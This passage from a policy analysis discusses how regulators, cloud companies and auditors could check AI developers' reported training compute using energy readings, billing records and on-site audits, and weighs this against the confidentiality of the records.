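The building meter is most useful for machines that should be doing only inference. If the developer has already declared a large training run in the same building, finding a training rhythm reveals nothing new. Even when the method detects training, it does not measure how many operations the training used.

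Energy bills provide a rougher check. Suppose the 14 million hours listed as idle in the table were really spent training, and a chip uses 500 watts more when training than when idle. The cluster would have used 7 gigawatt-hours more than expected, or about 3 megawatts on average. A building with 100,000 H100s may draw more than 100 megawatts, so changes in cooling could easily obscure the difference. Meters on individual server racks would show it more clearly.

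Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate a run's chip-hours from its energy use, which the AI Act already requires providers to document. They would treat a difference of more than tenfold between compute estimates as evidence of a false report. That tolerance is much too wide, because a developer whose model took 8.6×10^25 FLOP to train could report 0.9×10^25, which is below the European threshold, without exceeding the tenfold limit.

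### Who should check, and what they would see

The best internal checker is a team that knows the infrastructure but doesn't train models, since researchers may have an interest in keeping a run below a review threshold. Even a perfect balance for one cluster doesn't cover work on another, so finance staff can help by comparing the list of clusters with equipment purchases and cloud invoices. An invoice for machines that don't appear in any balance is a clear sign that the accounting is incomplete.

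Cloud companies can check rented machines independently. According to Heim and colleagues, customers would find it difficult or impossible to alter the billing data on hardware and hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an audit could use such data, though for the purpose of enforcing American export controls. The cloud company would link its allocation logs to each customer, convert the hours into FLOP, add up the jobs, and compare their hours with the hours it billed. It would report the results twice a year to the government or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate this approach as only moderately effective and "relatively invasive". They add that cloud companies would need to share information because one customer may use several of them.

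Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company's records are less independent if it also owns the developer or works closely with it. They also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where European regulators may have no power to demand records. They suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to support their own reports. This would help an honest developer prove its figures, but it wouldn't reveal much about a developer that chose not to take part.

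An outside auditor can look at all the developer's clusters together, including machines it owns. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could include such a check. But the more closely an auditor looks, the more the records reveal about the developer's work:

| Evidence | What it helps to confirm | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Accelerator-hours and dates | The size and timing of training runs |
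| Building power readings | Whether the machines were busy | Daily patterns of activity |
| Telemetry from each chip | Operations, and the likely type of work | How efficient the developer's software is |
| Checkpoint logs and configurations | Which run a job belongs to | The model's size and design, and the training method |

Even a run's size and timing could be valuable to a competitor, and some cloud companies develop their own AI models. Very detailed power readings are even more sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's design and weights from physical measurements. Slow readings from a building meter contain far less detail, which is another reason to prefer them when they are good enough.

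An auditor can inspect these records without removing them from the site. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this the way nuclear inspectors do, who read monitoring equipment on site under the owner's supervision. The developer could replace the names of models and users with codes, and the auditor could check the balance for the whole cluster. The auditor would need to see checkpoint logs and configurations only for the largest unexplained jobs and a random sample of the others. The report to the regulator could then give the totals, the size of the remainder and the number of jobs checked, without describing how the developer trains its models.
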